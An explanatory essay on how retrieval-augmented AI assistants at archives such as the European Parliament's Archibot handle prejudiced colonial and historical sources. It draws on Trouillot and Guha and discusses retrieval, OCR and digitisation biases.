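# How AI assistants should answer from historically biased archives

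## What an archival assistant is and what it can do with a prejudiced source

An archival assistant is an AI system that answers questions from a collection of historical records. A person types a question in ordinary language, software searches the digitised documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes a reply that cites the documents it used. Many of these documents are period sources, meaning they were made at or near the time they describe. Many also carry a period prejudice, which is a demeaning or one-sided view of a group that the writer took for granted. A reply in modern prose has to handle that view in some way, even if the people who built the system never considered it.

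An imaginary reader, whose great-grandfather cut cane in a British sugar colony, asks her national library's assistant why the workers on the Clayton estate stopped work in 1893. The library has digitised the planters' weekly newspaper, and the assistant finds a single report there: "Some forty coolies, an idle race when unwatched, quitted Clayton on Tuesday at the bidding of agitators." "Coolie" was the colonists' word for an indentured Asian labourer, and is now an insult. A magistrate's file in another archive, which the assistant can't access, lists 212 labourers who walked out because the manager had withheld their wages.

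She asked for a cause, and the only explanation in the collection is an editor's contemptuous one. If the assistant repeats it, a public library will have told her that her great-grandfather's people were lazy. If it declines to answer, she loses the collection's only record of the event. It could replace "coolies" with "indentured labourers", which is kinder and more exact, but then she wouldn't learn the word she needs to search the paper herself, or how the planters talked. It could also suggest that the quarrel was probably about pay, which happens to be right, but it would have no evidence for that.

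Clayton is invented, but the situation is plausible. Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) point out in *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* that institutions with colonial-era records are already experimenting with AI that searches the records and answers questions in natural language.

### How a passage gets from the page into the answer

Nearly all these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a collection and a language model writes an answer from them. RAG is meant to make the model rely on the passages rather than on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training.

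Before an archival assistant can answer questions, staff scan the pages and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into text, with mistakes wherever the paper has decayed, the scan is poor or the typeface is odd. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026) used language models to correct such mistakes in 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001. This cut the rate of wrong characters by up to 45% and of wrong words by up to 61%. Earlier attempts elsewhere had mixed results, partly because the models corrected too much. A model that changes old spelling could in principle also change old vocabulary before any reader sees the text.

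A newspaper issue is too long and covers too many subjects to compare with a question, so software cuts the text into chunks, short passages that it can search and retrieve individually. *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delépine, 2025) describes this procedure for Archibot, the assistant at the European Parliament's archives. Its chunks are about 300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and they overlap so that a sentence at a boundary isn't cut in half. Each chunk is stored with metadata such as the document's type, reference number, title and year. It doesn't include the masthead, advertisements and neighbouring columns that a reader of the paper itself would see, unless someone has entered them in the metadata.

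Next comes the embedding. A separate model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in Archibot's case, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model converts that too. Treating the two lists as arrows in space, the system measures the angle between them:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the question and c is the chunk. The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are barely related.

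Searching by meaning lets a question about "workers" find a report about "coolies". Keyword search matches strings of letters, so it handles the vocabulary of old sources badly. The Islam West Africa Collection's *Ask AI* page gives the example of a search for "hajj", which can miss an article on the "pilgrimage to Mecca", while a search for "hadj" returns articles on the pilgrimage along with those mentioning any man with the honorific "El Hadj".

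Keyword search is still useful, especially for names, so Archibot combines the 10 best results by keyword with the 20 best by meaning. A further model then scores all 30 for relevance. Archibot keeps at most eight, and only those that score above 40% of the top score. If the best passage scores 0.90, for example, it drops any passage at 0.36 or below. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested a pipeline with this kind of second scoring on 384 questions. It scored 87% on a standard measure of ranking, compared with 66% for keyword search. The measure is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

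The software now builds a prompt from the question, the surviving passages and a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Web Archives*, Davis (2025) used the standing instructions to tell the model not to guess, and when the search found nothing, it often replied that it could not find the information. Delépine reports that Archibot's "temperature", which controls how freely a model varies its wording, is set to zero. Instructions about prejudice would also belong in this prompt. Without them, the model responds to prejudiced sources as its training has shaped it to.

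Finally, the model writes the answer, and the interface shows the documents that went into it so that readers can check it. The answer may still not follow from the documents, because models sometimes ignore the instruction not to guess, as Davis also found. *How not to deploy generative AI*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, reports that the model gave "Robert Schuman 7", which looks very much like a street address in Brussels, as the name of a first president during the European Parliament's own trials.

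### The assistants in use and what they invite people to ask

Archibot is the best-known archival assistant. Euronews (2024) reported its launch in October 2024, when it let users question more than two million official documents, dating back to 1952, through Anthropic's model Claude. In August 2026 the home page of the Archives of the European Parliament still offered it, under the slogan "Ask the Archives". In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, the historian Finola Finn and the philosopher Donal Khosrowi object to slogans of this type. They record that one of Archibot's suggested questions was "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" and cite a 2024 figure that each reply drew on at most ten documents, from 75,000 quality-checked files out of the 1.5 million then available. Delépine later gives a maximum of eight, so on either count each reply draws on a very small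 part of the archive.

Luxembourg's national library opened its chat earlier, in October 2023, as a free experiment, according to its *Eluxemburgensia.lu now has a new chatbot* (2023). Users log in with a reader's card or a Google account. According to the help page of eLuxemburgensia, the library's portal for digitised material, the chat searches eight million articles for German and French ones, whatever the language of the question, and passes a selection to ChatGPT. On the same page, the library suggests asking for a price list of houses sold on Boulevard Royal, but warns that the chat cannot list every opening date of the Schueberfouer, the annual funfair, unless a single article contains them all. Historians who tried the chat in a workshop reported by C2DH (2024), the University of Luxembourg's centre for contemporary history, thought it strongest on specific, structured questions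 about people and events. The chat remains in service, and according to the library's *Annual Report 2025*, the national libraries of Belgium, Slovenia and Latvia attended a workshop that May and were interested in building their own.

The US National Archives (NARA) has moved more slowly than its early publicity suggested. 404 Media's *‘AI-Mazing Tech-Venture’* reported in 2024 that NARA planned to release a public chatbot, "Archie", that December. NARA's inventory of AI projects, updated in February 2026, lists "ArchiAI" as a pilot still in progress and describes a tool that searches the catalogue by meaning. The inventory lists a chat interface to the records separately, as "planned for future pilot", with no date.

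Other archives let people search their collections with the AI assistants they already use, instead of running a chatbot themselves. The Islam West Africa Collection (IWAC), which a single researcher, Frédérick Madore, built and maintains, holds over 14,500 documents on Muslim public life in six countries. It first developed a chatbot prototype. The collection's *IWAC chatbot* page gives "What were the difficulties of organising the pilgrimage to Mecca in Togo?" as a sample question and acknowledges that answers can reflect the biases of the documents retrieved. *Beyond Keywords* (Madore, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which Claude or ChatGPT can search the collection through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data. A file of written instructions, called the "skill", sets out a research method for the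 assistant to follow. An assistant on the collection's own website is planned but not yet built.

The Swedish National Archives (Riksarkivet) opened a similar connection on 1 September 2026, in a beta test that runs to the end of the year. According to Riksarkivet's *Test our new AI integration*, the connection covers the finding aids of 80,000 archives, over 50 million images and machine transcriptions of millions of handwritten documents. Riksarkivet invites researchers to have an assistant summarise travel diaries or court records from the 1600s, and cautions that assistants can "misunderstand, misquote, or simply be wrong". With both connections, the model chooses its own searches, often several in a row, but this is still RAG because the model retrieves material before it writes.

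These invitations call for quite different answers. The one for a list of house prices calls for facts. "How did the Béninois press cover Tabaski?", a suggestion from the Islam West Africa Collection about the feast of Eid al-Adha, is about the newspapers' own coverage, so a sensible reply will almost certainly mention whose coverage it is. Finn and Khosrowi quote a suggestion from the Luxembourg portal to summarise what happened on 1 January 1944, when Germany occupied the country. The National Library of Luxembourg lists the occupiers' official gazette for 1940 to 1944 among the portal's wartime holdings, while the two resistance papers it names date from 1940 to 1942. If the chat draws on titles like these, it has to build a plain account of the day from what the occupiers chose to print.

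### Voicing, flagging and correcting

An assistant with a prejudiced passage in its prompt, and a question to answer from it, has roughly three responses open to it.

Voicing means stating the source's view in the assistant's own words, or in character, without marking it as the source's. An assistant voicing Clayton's view might write, "About forty coolies left the estate because they were idle and agitators had stirred them up." Adding a reference to the end of that sentence would still leave it as voicing, because the reader would know where the claim came from but the assistant would still be making it. Voicing in character is rarer. A recent example is the talking avatar of the president in the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026).

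Flagging means reporting a view while stating whose it is and what limits it, as in "The planters' newspaper blamed idleness and agitators, but its report does not include the workers' own account." To write this sentence, the assistant needs to know the record's provenance, which covers who made it, when, for what purpose and how it reached the collection. Here, it has to know that the newspaper belonged to the planters, but it does not need to know what really happened.

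An assistant corrects a source when it changes, replaces, contradicts or leaves out what the source says, for reasons that come from outside the source. Using the magistrate's file, it might answer, "In 1893, 212 indentured labourers stopped work at Clayton because the manager had withheld their wages." A reader could not tell from this answer that the newspaper had given a different account. The assistant can also correct openly by showing the old version beside the new, which both flags and corrects the source. Answers often combine methods in this way because one sentence of a source may contain several things that need different handling.

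### A fact, a word, a judgement, and what is missing

The Clayton report gives the number of people who walked out as 40, when it was 212. If another record survives, it can settle a point like this. The mistake may not involve any prejudice, or even be the editor's, since OCR software can misread a figure that the printer set correctly.

The problem with "coolies" is the word itself, which is insulting, though the editor may have used it for the right people. Replacing it with a modern term can change the claim. The Islam West Africa Collection warns that assistants may treat *intégrisme*, *fondamentalisme* and *salafisme* as interchangeable when the differences between them are real. An assistant that swapped one for another to sound neutral might assign people to a movement they never joined.

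"An idle race when unwatched" is a judgement of a whole people rather than a report of an event, so a pay-book can't refute it as it can refute "forty". But judgements also depend on facts, and sometimes obscure them. "At the bidding of agitators" combines a factual claim that somebody urged the workers to leave, a belittling name for whoever did so, and a suggestion that the workers had no grievance of their own. An assistant might have grounds to contradict only one of these.

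Omission is a fourth problem. The report does not mention wages. Even if the editor had counted the strikers correctly, called them labourers and kept his opinion of them to himself, readers still would not have learned the reason for the strike, and an assistant would have had no phrase to mark or replace. The editor is not always responsible for such a gap. Davis notes that collections reflect the exclusions of the societies that produced them, so the missing account may never have entered the archive. It may also be elsewhere in the same article, since the eLuxemburgensia help page explains that the chat splits long articles into sections and sometimes answers from the less relevant one. A model cannot determine why the account is missing from the passage in its prompt alone.

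## How prejudices and gaps get into an archive

The workers' account at Clayton went missing long before any software searched for it. Historians were studying such losses well before archives had chatbots, and their work helps show which losses an assistant could make up for and which it will probably carry into its answers.

### Trouillot's four moments

The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the past*, named four moments at which silences enter history. People make sources, which record some things and not others. They make archives by collecting and keeping some of those sources. They make narratives by retrieving some of what the archives hold. Finally, they give some narratives "retrospective significance", so that a country teaches and commemorates one event while another is left out.

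All four could happen at Clayton. The editor left the wage dispute out of his report. The archives added to the silence by putting the newspaper and the magistrate's file in different institutions, and an assistant that answers from the newspaper alone would leave the dispute out of its narrative too. If schools then taught the sugar boom but not the strike, few people would think to ask about it. Trouillot warned that these moments overlap in practice. He separated them because silences differ in kind, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

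He also thought of silencing as something people do. In a passage quoted by the magazine Overland, he compared silencing a fact to putting a silencer on a gun. But silencing isn't always planned, since Finn and Khosrowi include luck among the things that decide which records survive.

Trouillot used the example of a strike, which he argued is a strike only if the workers think they are striking. Workers might also be absent because they had agreed to stay at home if more than ten inches of snow fell. A competent account therefore has to give their reasons and aims, at least in paraphrase. The planters' newspaper talked of agitators instead, so by that standard it didn't describe a strike.

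Trouillot's best-known example is the Haitian Revolution. Between 1791 and 1804, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew their masters, defeated the army Napoleon sent and founded an independent state. Western historians then gave the revolution very little attention. Trouillot blamed this partly on unequal power over sources, archives and narratives, but he thought the neglect began earlier. The revolution was "unthinkable as it happened", so those who wrote about it at the time had already treated it as insignificant, whatever else they recorded. He claimed no new facts in his chapter on the revolution, "not even neglected ones". He compared opinions from the time with later histories of the revolution and general histories of the world to show the same dismissal in each.

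Another chapter of the book is about a former slave who became a colonel in that revolution and whom historians had forgotten. The evidence, though thin, was already in the documents, and Trouillot only had to rearrange it. An assistant with good search might help with a case like the colonel's, but at Clayton it would need access to the magistrate's file. Neither better search nor more documents would be enough to correct the dismissal of the whole revolution, because the documents themselves contain it.

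### Reading one file in two ways

A file written by one side in a conflict can still be useful to someone studying the other. Historians of colonised people have long read such files "against the grain", an expression that goes back to the critic Walter Benjamin. They use a document for a purpose its author didn't intend, and look for things the author mentioned in passing or tried to play down. Ann Laura Stoler, an anthropologist who worked on the archives of the Dutch East Indies, thought scholars often did this before they knew what the grain was. In *Along the Archival Grain* (2009) she proposed following the officials' own habits first: what they believed they needed to know, how they sorted people into categories, whose word they trusted and where they were unsure of themselves.

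File 54222 in the records of the India Office, the British department that governed India, can be read in both ways. It covers an 1831 rising of Muslim peasants led by Titu Mir at Barasat, near Calcutta, and the historian Ranajit Guha used it in "The Prose of Counter-Insurgency" (1983). In an order dated 10 November 1831, Colonel Casement of the government's military department called out an infantry battalion, with artillery, against "fanatic" insurgents who were committing atrocities and had driven off the local authorities' men. The file also contains a letter that two senior officials, Metcalfe and Blunt, sent to the East India Company's directors in April 1832. Guha cites the letter to support his claim that the rebels had tried petitions and appeals before they fought.

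A historian reading against the grain can compare the April letter with the November order and recover a sequence that Casement left out, in which people with a grievance first asked for redress and only later took up arms. Reading along the grain, the same historian would notice that Casement told the magistrate to supply information but not to interfere with the soldiers, and that he expected the campaign to end before the troops needed more ammunition than they could carry. The date also shows that the authorities recognised an insurrection only on the day they decided to crush it, though according to Guha they already knew of Titu Mir's peaceful preaching and had thought it unimportant.

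An assistant that retrieved only the November order could describe the government's state of mind in detail, but it would miss the petitions in the same file.

Reading against the grain also depends on officials having been interested enough in people to write about them. Nigam explains in *The rumour of Maoism* that Guha was fairly hopeful about this because a government fighting a revolt has to keep describing the rebels, so they appear throughout its records. People who gave the authorities no trouble left fewer traces. Hardly more than a name survives for some of the enslaved women the scholar Saidiya Hartman has written about.

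### Guha's three kinds of writing about revolt

In *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency*, Guha complained that historians of peasant revolts in British India had left out the peasants' reasons. Some compared the risings to storms, earthquakes, forest fires or epidemics. Others explained them by what he called "an enumeration of causes", such as hunger or forced labour, and treated the revolt as a reflex. Guha argued against both that peasants had too much to lose to rebel without thinking. They petitioned or negotiated first at Rangpur in 1783, at Barasat in 1831, in the Santal rising of 1855 and in the "blue mutiny" of 1860. Before several revolts their representatives also consulted one another, sometimes for a long time.

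To find out how the reasons had disappeared, he divided the writing about the revolts into primary, secondary and tertiary discourse, by how soon after the events people wrote and how openly they took the government's side.

Primary discourse is what people on the spot wrote for the government's use during the revolt or just after it. Guha counted it as official even when the writer was a planter, missionary, landlord or moneylender, because these people depended on colonial rule. Officials sometimes preserved the rebels' own statements, but as enclosures to official letters, in support of an administrative argument.

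His two main examples are Casement's order and a note that W. C. Taylor, a railway employee, wrote to a colleague on 7 July 1855. Taylor reported that four or five thousand armed Santals, a people of eastern India, had gathered about eight miles away. The supposed cause was that one of their gods had appeared in human form and intended to rule that part of the country. The god had reportedly ordered them to kill all Europeans and influential Indians. Taylor wanted troops because he feared being murdered. Within two weeks this frightened and partly second-hand note was in the government's records, attached to a magistrate's letter.

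Guha separated the phrases in both documents that report something from those that interpret it, and printed the interpretations in italics. He also broke Casement's order into a sequence of seven steps: atrocities, defiance, the arrival of the news, the decision to use the army, and then the parts assigned to the infantry, the artillery and the magistrate. At each step in such a sequence, the writer could have put something else. Casement, for example, could have mentioned the petitions where he wrote of defiance.

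Guha then listed the officials' interpretations and wrote the opposite beside each one. He headed the columns "terrible" and "fine", a contrast he took from Mao Zedong.

| The officials' term | Guha's opposite |
|---|---|
| Insurgents | Peasants |
| Fanatic | Islamic puritan |
| Daring and wanton atrocities against the inhabitants | Resistance to oppression |
| Defying the authority of the state | Revolt against the landlords |
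| Disturbing the public peace | Struggle for a better order |
| Intending to attack, rob and kill | Intending to punish oppressors |
| One of their gods will reign as king | Santal self-government |

The left-hand column makes up what Guha called the code of counter-insurgency. He used "code" because the terms support one another. Once the peasants are called insurgents, their meeting is a threat and the army's arrival is the restoration of order. He also believed the two columns left no room for neutrality.

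The terms in the right-hand column are Guha's judgements rather than corrections, so an assistant that substituted them for the official terms would be adopting his view. "Resistance to oppression" is as much a judgement as "atrocities", and anyone who was attacked at Barasat might have preferred "atrocities". The last row can also be challenged on the evidence. In *Interpreting the Santal Rebellion*, Peter B. Andersen disputes the reading of the 1855 rising as a peasant rebellion that the British misrepresented as an ethnic one. He argues that it had religious as well as social motives, and points to letters in which its leaders tried and failed to win over Hindu landlords. If he is right, "self-government" captures the politics in Taylor's report but leaves out the god, who mattered to the rebels.

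### How the officials' view reached the history books

In Guha's scheme, secondary discourse is what administrators wrote for the public, either memoirs or histories of events they had taken no part in. These books look more detached than the files. Guha tested that impression by comparing what one man wrote at different times.

Mark Thornhill was the magistrate of Mathura, in northern India, during the great rebellion of 1857. An official letter he wrote in August 1858 covers 14 May 1857 in 57 words. News arrived that mutineers were approaching, Europeans from the north of the district confirmed it, and he sent the women and other non-combatants to Agra. His memoir, published in 1884, leads up to the same day with three pages on the preceding four and a half months. He describes his large income, his horses and servants, his silver, his stock of shawls, pearls and diamonds, and a drawing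 room full of flowers that he never saw looking that way again. The facts of the day are much the same, but the reader now meets the rebels as the people who are about to wreck that room. Guha observes that whenever Thornhill has to choose between the two sides in the memoir, he chooses the one he chose as magistrate.

J. C. Price, an official, had no such memories to protect when he published a history of the 1799 Chuar rebellion in 1874. He wrote it for the "casual reader" as well as for future administrators. Guha estimates that nearly a fifth of the part on 1799 is direct quotation from the old documents, and that much of the rest is summary that barely alters them. Price adopted the feelings of the besieged British officers along with their words, then went further than they had. He reproached them for not going out to fight in person, and thought many of his contemporaries would have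 found catching a Chuar raider better sport than the biggest bear in the jungle.

Price's book is the clearest example of how an official view can pass into a history. He read one side's papers with enjoyment and condensed them, and he didn't need to invent or suppress anything.

Sympathy for the peasants did not always prevent this. W. W. Hunter, a colonial historian, opposed the East India Company's exploitation of the Santals, but according to Andersen he saw their 1855 rising as a peaceful demonstration that went wrong. His account is much kinder than Taylor's, but he still denies that the rebels meant to rebel.

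Tertiary discourse is the work of later historians, many of whom condemned British rule. Josep Fontana, in the prologue to the Spanish collection, summarises Guha's objection that even historians on the left made the risings an episode in the struggle for national freedom or for socialism, and so gave the rebels a part in someone else's story. The historian Vinay Lal writes that colonial historians saw the risings as a "law and order" problem, while nationalists saw them as an immature form of nationalist or socialist feeling.

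Guha thus charges later historians with two faults. They relied on official files, or on books like Price's that administrators had made from them, without examining the code the officials wrote in. They also attributed their own outlook to the peasants, as the abstract of *The Prose of Counter-Insurgency* makes clear. The second fault would remain even if every historian had handled the files with care.

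### Why a summary can repeat the process

A language model that summarises colonial files does something quite close to what Price did. Suppose an assistant retrieves Casement's order and writes, "In November 1831 the government sent troops to Barasat after insurgents attacked local people and defied the authorities." The assistant has dropped "fanatic" and "wanton", so a reader might well find the sentence fair, but it keeps Casement's sequence of events, still omits the petitions, and now presents the colonel's view as the assistant's own.

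The grammar of the answer adds to this. Guha thought the past tense and the third person gave administrators' histories much of their air of impartiality. Taylor's fear is obvious in his note because he writes as a man who expects to be attacked. When an assistant turns the note into "Some 4,000 to 5,000 Santals gathered, intending to kill all Europeans", it repeats the accusation without the fear, so its reader has less reason to be suspicious than Taylor's colleague did.

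Agreement between passages can also mislead. A search might return a 1799 dispatch about the Chuars, a page of Price and a paragraph from a later history that relied on Price. A model could easily treat these as three independent sources when they are one. Historians make this mistake too, but they can usually check a footnote, while a retrieved chunk may be missing the footnote that shows the connection.

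Guha's essay is about historians, so it can't establish how often language models do any of this. Models have some advantages over Price. They can draw on what later scholars wrote about a revolt, and Finn and Khosrowi say existing archival assistants sometimes pointed out possible bias in the documents they selected. But telling a reader that an order came from a British colonel, though useful, doesn't show that the order says "defied" where it might have said "petitioned." Guha refused to assume that a history was slanted just because a colonial official wrote it, and insisted on examining the wording.

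### Catalogues and scanners

Archivists describe a document before a reader or a model sees it. They give each file a title, a date, a creator and some subject terms, and these choices can repeat an old prejudice or add a new one. Suppose the archive had catalogued the Clayton magistrate's papers as "Coolie disturbances, 1893". A file about unpaid wages would then appear to be about disorder. RAG systems often attach the title to every chunk, so the model would read "disturbances" just before the evidence that the workers had grounds for complaint. Because catalogues are written in the institution's voice, little would indicate to the model or the reader that the word came from a policeman or a planter.

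*Introduction to Knowledge Production in the Black and African Digital Humanities*, an article on the archives of Portuguese colonial rule in Africa, cites the historian Sara Collini. She favours well-organised metadata that researchers can link across collections, but warns of "digital violence" when the people who create it repeat categories that colonial agents imposed. Linking makes metadata useful, but it also spreads a bad category from one catalogue to many. Some archives now revise their old descriptions, though this doesn't change the wording of the documents themselves.

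Digitisation is another round of selection, because an archival assistant can reach only the records that somebody chose to scan. Finn and Khosrowi argue that these choices have often left marginalised groups even less represented. Scanning and transcription also remove clues that historians use in paper records, such as changes of ink or handwriting and crossed-out passages.

The article on Portuguese Africa gives several reasons why some records are put online before others. Foreign donors pay for many African projects, and they have tended to favour short-term rescues of endangered documents over the long-term upkeep of local archives. Popular demand also matters. Early American projects put the life stories of formerly enslaved people online, while slave traders' ledgers got less attention. Few readers would regret that preference for the victims' own words, but it left a gap for anyone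 studying the business of slavery.

When records haven't been digitised, it can look as if they never existed. In Angola, local rulers adopted writing through their dealings with the Portuguese, corresponded with the Portuguese king and with one another, and kept their own papers. To the north, the kings of Kongo also had an archive. War probably scattered or destroyed much of it, but in 1698 King Pedro IV could still show visiting missionaries a papal letter from 1677. *Introduction to Knowledge Production in the Black and African Digital Humanities* identifies the absence of such local archives from the digital world as a crucial source of bias in what people can learn about the African past. Finn and Khosrowi list the overseas archive in Lisbon, which holds papers written by Portugal's colonial agents, among the institutions planning or piloting an AI assistant. If that assistant found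 nothing from an Angolan ruler on some question, a user might conclude that Angolan rulers didn't write, when their letters might just not have been scanned.

To measure this kind of skew, a researcher needs to know what existed before anyone selected from it. Kaspar Beelen and colleagues developed a way to do this for British newspapers, the "environmental scan", in *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (2023). Victorian advertisers used annual press directories that listed the country's newspapers with details such as place of publication, price and political leaning. Beelen's team turned these directories into data and compared the digitised papers with the press as the directories recorded it.

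In a hypothetical county, the directory lists 50 papers, 15 of them Conservative, and a library has scanned ten, six of them Conservative. Conservative papers made up 30% of the county's press but make up 60% of the scans, twice their share. An assistant asked what "the newspapers" thought of a strike would be working from the 60% Conservative collection. A library that made this comparison could scan different papers next, or at least tell users that its collection leans Conservative.

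A directory compiled for advertisers probably missed some papers that were poor or didn't last long. It also leaves out people who had no newspaper. A scan of the colonial press around Clayton might show that the library had digitised every title ever printed there, even though the sugar workers wrote none of it.

### Prejudice as error and as evidence

The editor's phrase "an idle race when unwatched" deserves no trust as a statement about the workers. The editor offered no evidence for it, and people who stop work over unpaid wages are not being idle. It may therefore seem best to keep the phrase from readers.

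The same words are good evidence of what the editor could print in 1893 without expecting his subscribers to object. The phrase "when unwatched" suggests that those subscribers thought of supervision as the normal condition of work, so it would be useful to a historian studying how planters justified their overseers. Price's remark about bears is similarly worthless as a description of the Chuars, but it shows what a British official in 1874 thought fit for the casual reader.

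Whether a prejudiced sentence is an error or evidence depends on the question. The editor's opinion of the workers' race doesn't explain why they left, but it is the best answer the library has if the great-granddaughter asks how the planters talked about her family. An assistant that cleaned it up would then be withholding what she asked for. Many real questions, such as "What happened at Clayton in 1893?", could reasonably be read either way.

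Documents also need care as evidence of what people believed. Taylor was asking for soldiers and had reason to make the danger sound as great as possible, so his note is better evidence of what he thought would bring help than of what he privately believed. The Clayton editor wrote for people who employed indentured labour, and other colonists may have disagreed with him. An assistant could responsibly say that the planters' newspaper called the workers idle. It would need many more sources to say that "people at the time" thought so, and that claim would still overlook the workers themselves.

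## How retrieval changes which perspectives reach the answer

Even if the library had digitised everything about Clayton, including the magistrate's file, its assistant would read only a handful of passages, chosen by search software, before answering. The way the software ranks passages can unintentionally favour one decade, one archive or one kind of writer over another.

### Old words and new words

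*HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) measured how much the wording of a search matters, using 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in *Der Spiegel*, West Germany's leading news weekly. The researchers searched for articles on computers because the German words for them changed so much in those years. Early articles used *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"). By the late 1960s *Computer* had replaced it, and the 1970s added *EDV*, short for electronic data processing.

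The two historians listed terms for each decade and searched the whole collection with each list, keeping the 50 chunks closest in meaning. The 1950s terms drew 48% of their results from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the collection. The 1960s terms also drew 48% from their own decade. The 1970s terms drew 72% from the 1970s and none from the 1950s. Anyone searching with the 1970s terms, which are much closer to today's vocabulary, would have missed the years when the public debate about computers began.

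Putting all three lists into one query still left some years underrepresented and others overrepresented. Only 4.2% of the results came from 1950 to 1954, which make up 10.9% of the collection, while 29.2% came from 1965 to 1969, which make up 18.7%. A researcher who checked the results only by decade would have missed this, because the 1950s as a whole supplied 28.4% of the results and make up 23.6% of the collection.

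Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann don't blame the embedding model, since "computer" really is closer in meaning to "minicomputer" than "electronic brain" is. A second cause, they say, is a magazine's constant coverage of a subject for a few years, which fills the top of the ranking with dozens of similar chunks and pushes equally relevant ones from quieter years off the list. Keyword search didn't solve this. More than 61% of the articles it matched came from the 1970s and only 10.7% from the 1950s, although part of that gap must reflect how much more there was to report by the 1970s.

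### Respectful terms and hostile sources

Words for groups of people change too, often because the old word has become an insult. The *Der Spiegel* test didn't cover such words, so it can only suggest what might happen with "coolie".

The great-granddaughter would probably type "indentured labourers", a term the planters' newspaper may hardly ever have printed. Search by meaning should still connect her phrase with "coolies", but if that match is slightly weaker than others, the 1893 report may drop out of the results. A history of the colony written in the 1980s might use her exact phrase on every page. The assistant could then answer entirely from later writers, which might give her a better account of the strike but would tell her little about what people wrote at the time.

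Typing "coolies" could cause a different problem by fetching the most hostile sources and missing the most useful ones. Chunks that repeat the word are likely to discuss coolies as a class, as an editorial on "the coolie question" would, and a planters' paper would put its generalisations there. The magistrate's list would consist mostly of names and sums owed, and a petition from the workers would probably say "we", so neither would match the query closely. This won't always happen, because colonial officials also used the word in routine paperwork such as shipping lists.

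Library staff could adapt the *Der Spiegel* test by asking each question twice, once with the old term and once with the modern one, and comparing who wrote the top results.

The assistant can also search for several terms at once. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann trained a word model on the magazine, so that a search for *Computer* also suggests *Elektronenhirne*, a word that occurs only 16 times in the collection. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering* (2025) describes a related method for historical texts, which rewords the question in several ways and merges the ranked results. The paper reports steadier retrieval. At Clayton, the reader could ask about labourers and the software would also search for "coolies". She would need to know that it had done so to repeat the search in the newspaper.

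Assistants that choose their own searches, like those connected to the Swedish National Archives, could try both terms without special software. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann are wary of letting the model choose the searches, because users can't question choices they never see.

### Similar to the question but not useful for it

Even when a query uses the right words, the passage most similar to it isn't necessarily the most useful. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann retrieved 120 chunks of readers' letters for a query about public hopes and fears about computers and automation. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, use written criteria to score each chunk from 1 to 10 for how much it revealed about those hopes and fears. The rank correlation between these scores and the similarity scores was 0.275, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

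A 1956 item headed "Rationalisers out" scored 9 for relevance but ranked in the bottom quarter for similarity. It described older workers' fear that automatic machinery would displace them, but used the word "rationalisation" instead of the query's "automation". A 1953 text shared more of the query's vocabulary and ranked in the top half for similarity, but scored only 6 for relevance because it discussed technical progress in very general terms.

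Both sets of scores were tightly bunched, which may have lowered the correlation. The model's score is also a judgement and could be wrong. Four models that scored a smaller set of 30 letters put them in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but models with similar training could share a bias. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann worry that such training makes a model read old texts through present-day assumptions. For example, a model choosing passages about Clayton might score the editor's report lower because it is offensive, even when the reader has asked what planters thought.

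Readers' letters matter here because they come from people who weren't journalists. They make up 11% of the articles in the collection but only 3.9% of those containing a computing keyword, probably because readers wrote about machines and jobs in everyday words. In another run, search by meaning found 134 letters, 113 of which the keywords had missed. The model rated 26 of these 113 clearly relevant and the other 87 less so. Search by meaning made ordinary readers' views more likely to be found, but it also brought in a lot of noise. Keyword search matched 163 letters, only 21 of which search by meaning also found.

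### Reserving places for each period

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann address the missing early years with temporal windowing. The software divides the period into equal stretches and takes the same number of chunks from each, regardless of how they compare with chunks from other stretches.

In a made-up case, an assistant has room for six chunks on computers, and these are the best candidates:

| Decade | Similarity scores | Kept by ordinary search | Kept with windows |
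|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.71, 0.69 | None | 0.71, 0.69 |
| 1960s | 0.77, 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| 1970s | 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | All five | 0.82, 0.81 |

Ordinary search takes the six highest-scoring chunks, which leaves out the 1950s. Reserving two places for each decade, or windowing, brings the 1950s back, but it lowers the average similarity from about 0.80 to 0.76 and removes three good chunks from the 1970s. Windowing had the same effect with *Der Spiegel*, where the articles it added came mainly from the 1950s and had an average similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.753 for the articles they replaced.

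That trade-off is worthwhile when the question is about change over time, but less so when it is about a single event. If the magazine had printed nothing relevant in the early 1950s, the places reserved for those years would go to irrelevant articles. HistoRAG therefore lets researchers change the windows or switch them off. It also has them accept or reject the retrieved passages before a model interprets them, on the principle that missing a relevant source does more harm than reading a marginal one.

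Murugaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-RAG for historical newspapers*, made the opposite choice by searching only documents on the same topic as the question. This gives quicker and more precise answers but loses some relevant material. That trade-off may suit a public assistant, whose users mostly won't sort through 120 passages. The lost material could well include accounts from people who described the topic in unusual words, like the workers who feared "rationalisation".

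### Misread words, dates and names

Search can also fail because optical character recognition (OCR) software misread the page. *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 60,000 questions about old texts in English, French and German, and found that OCR errors made the answers worse. In one example, a model copied the misspelling "Bürgermeistet" for *Bürgermeister* (mayor) into its reply.

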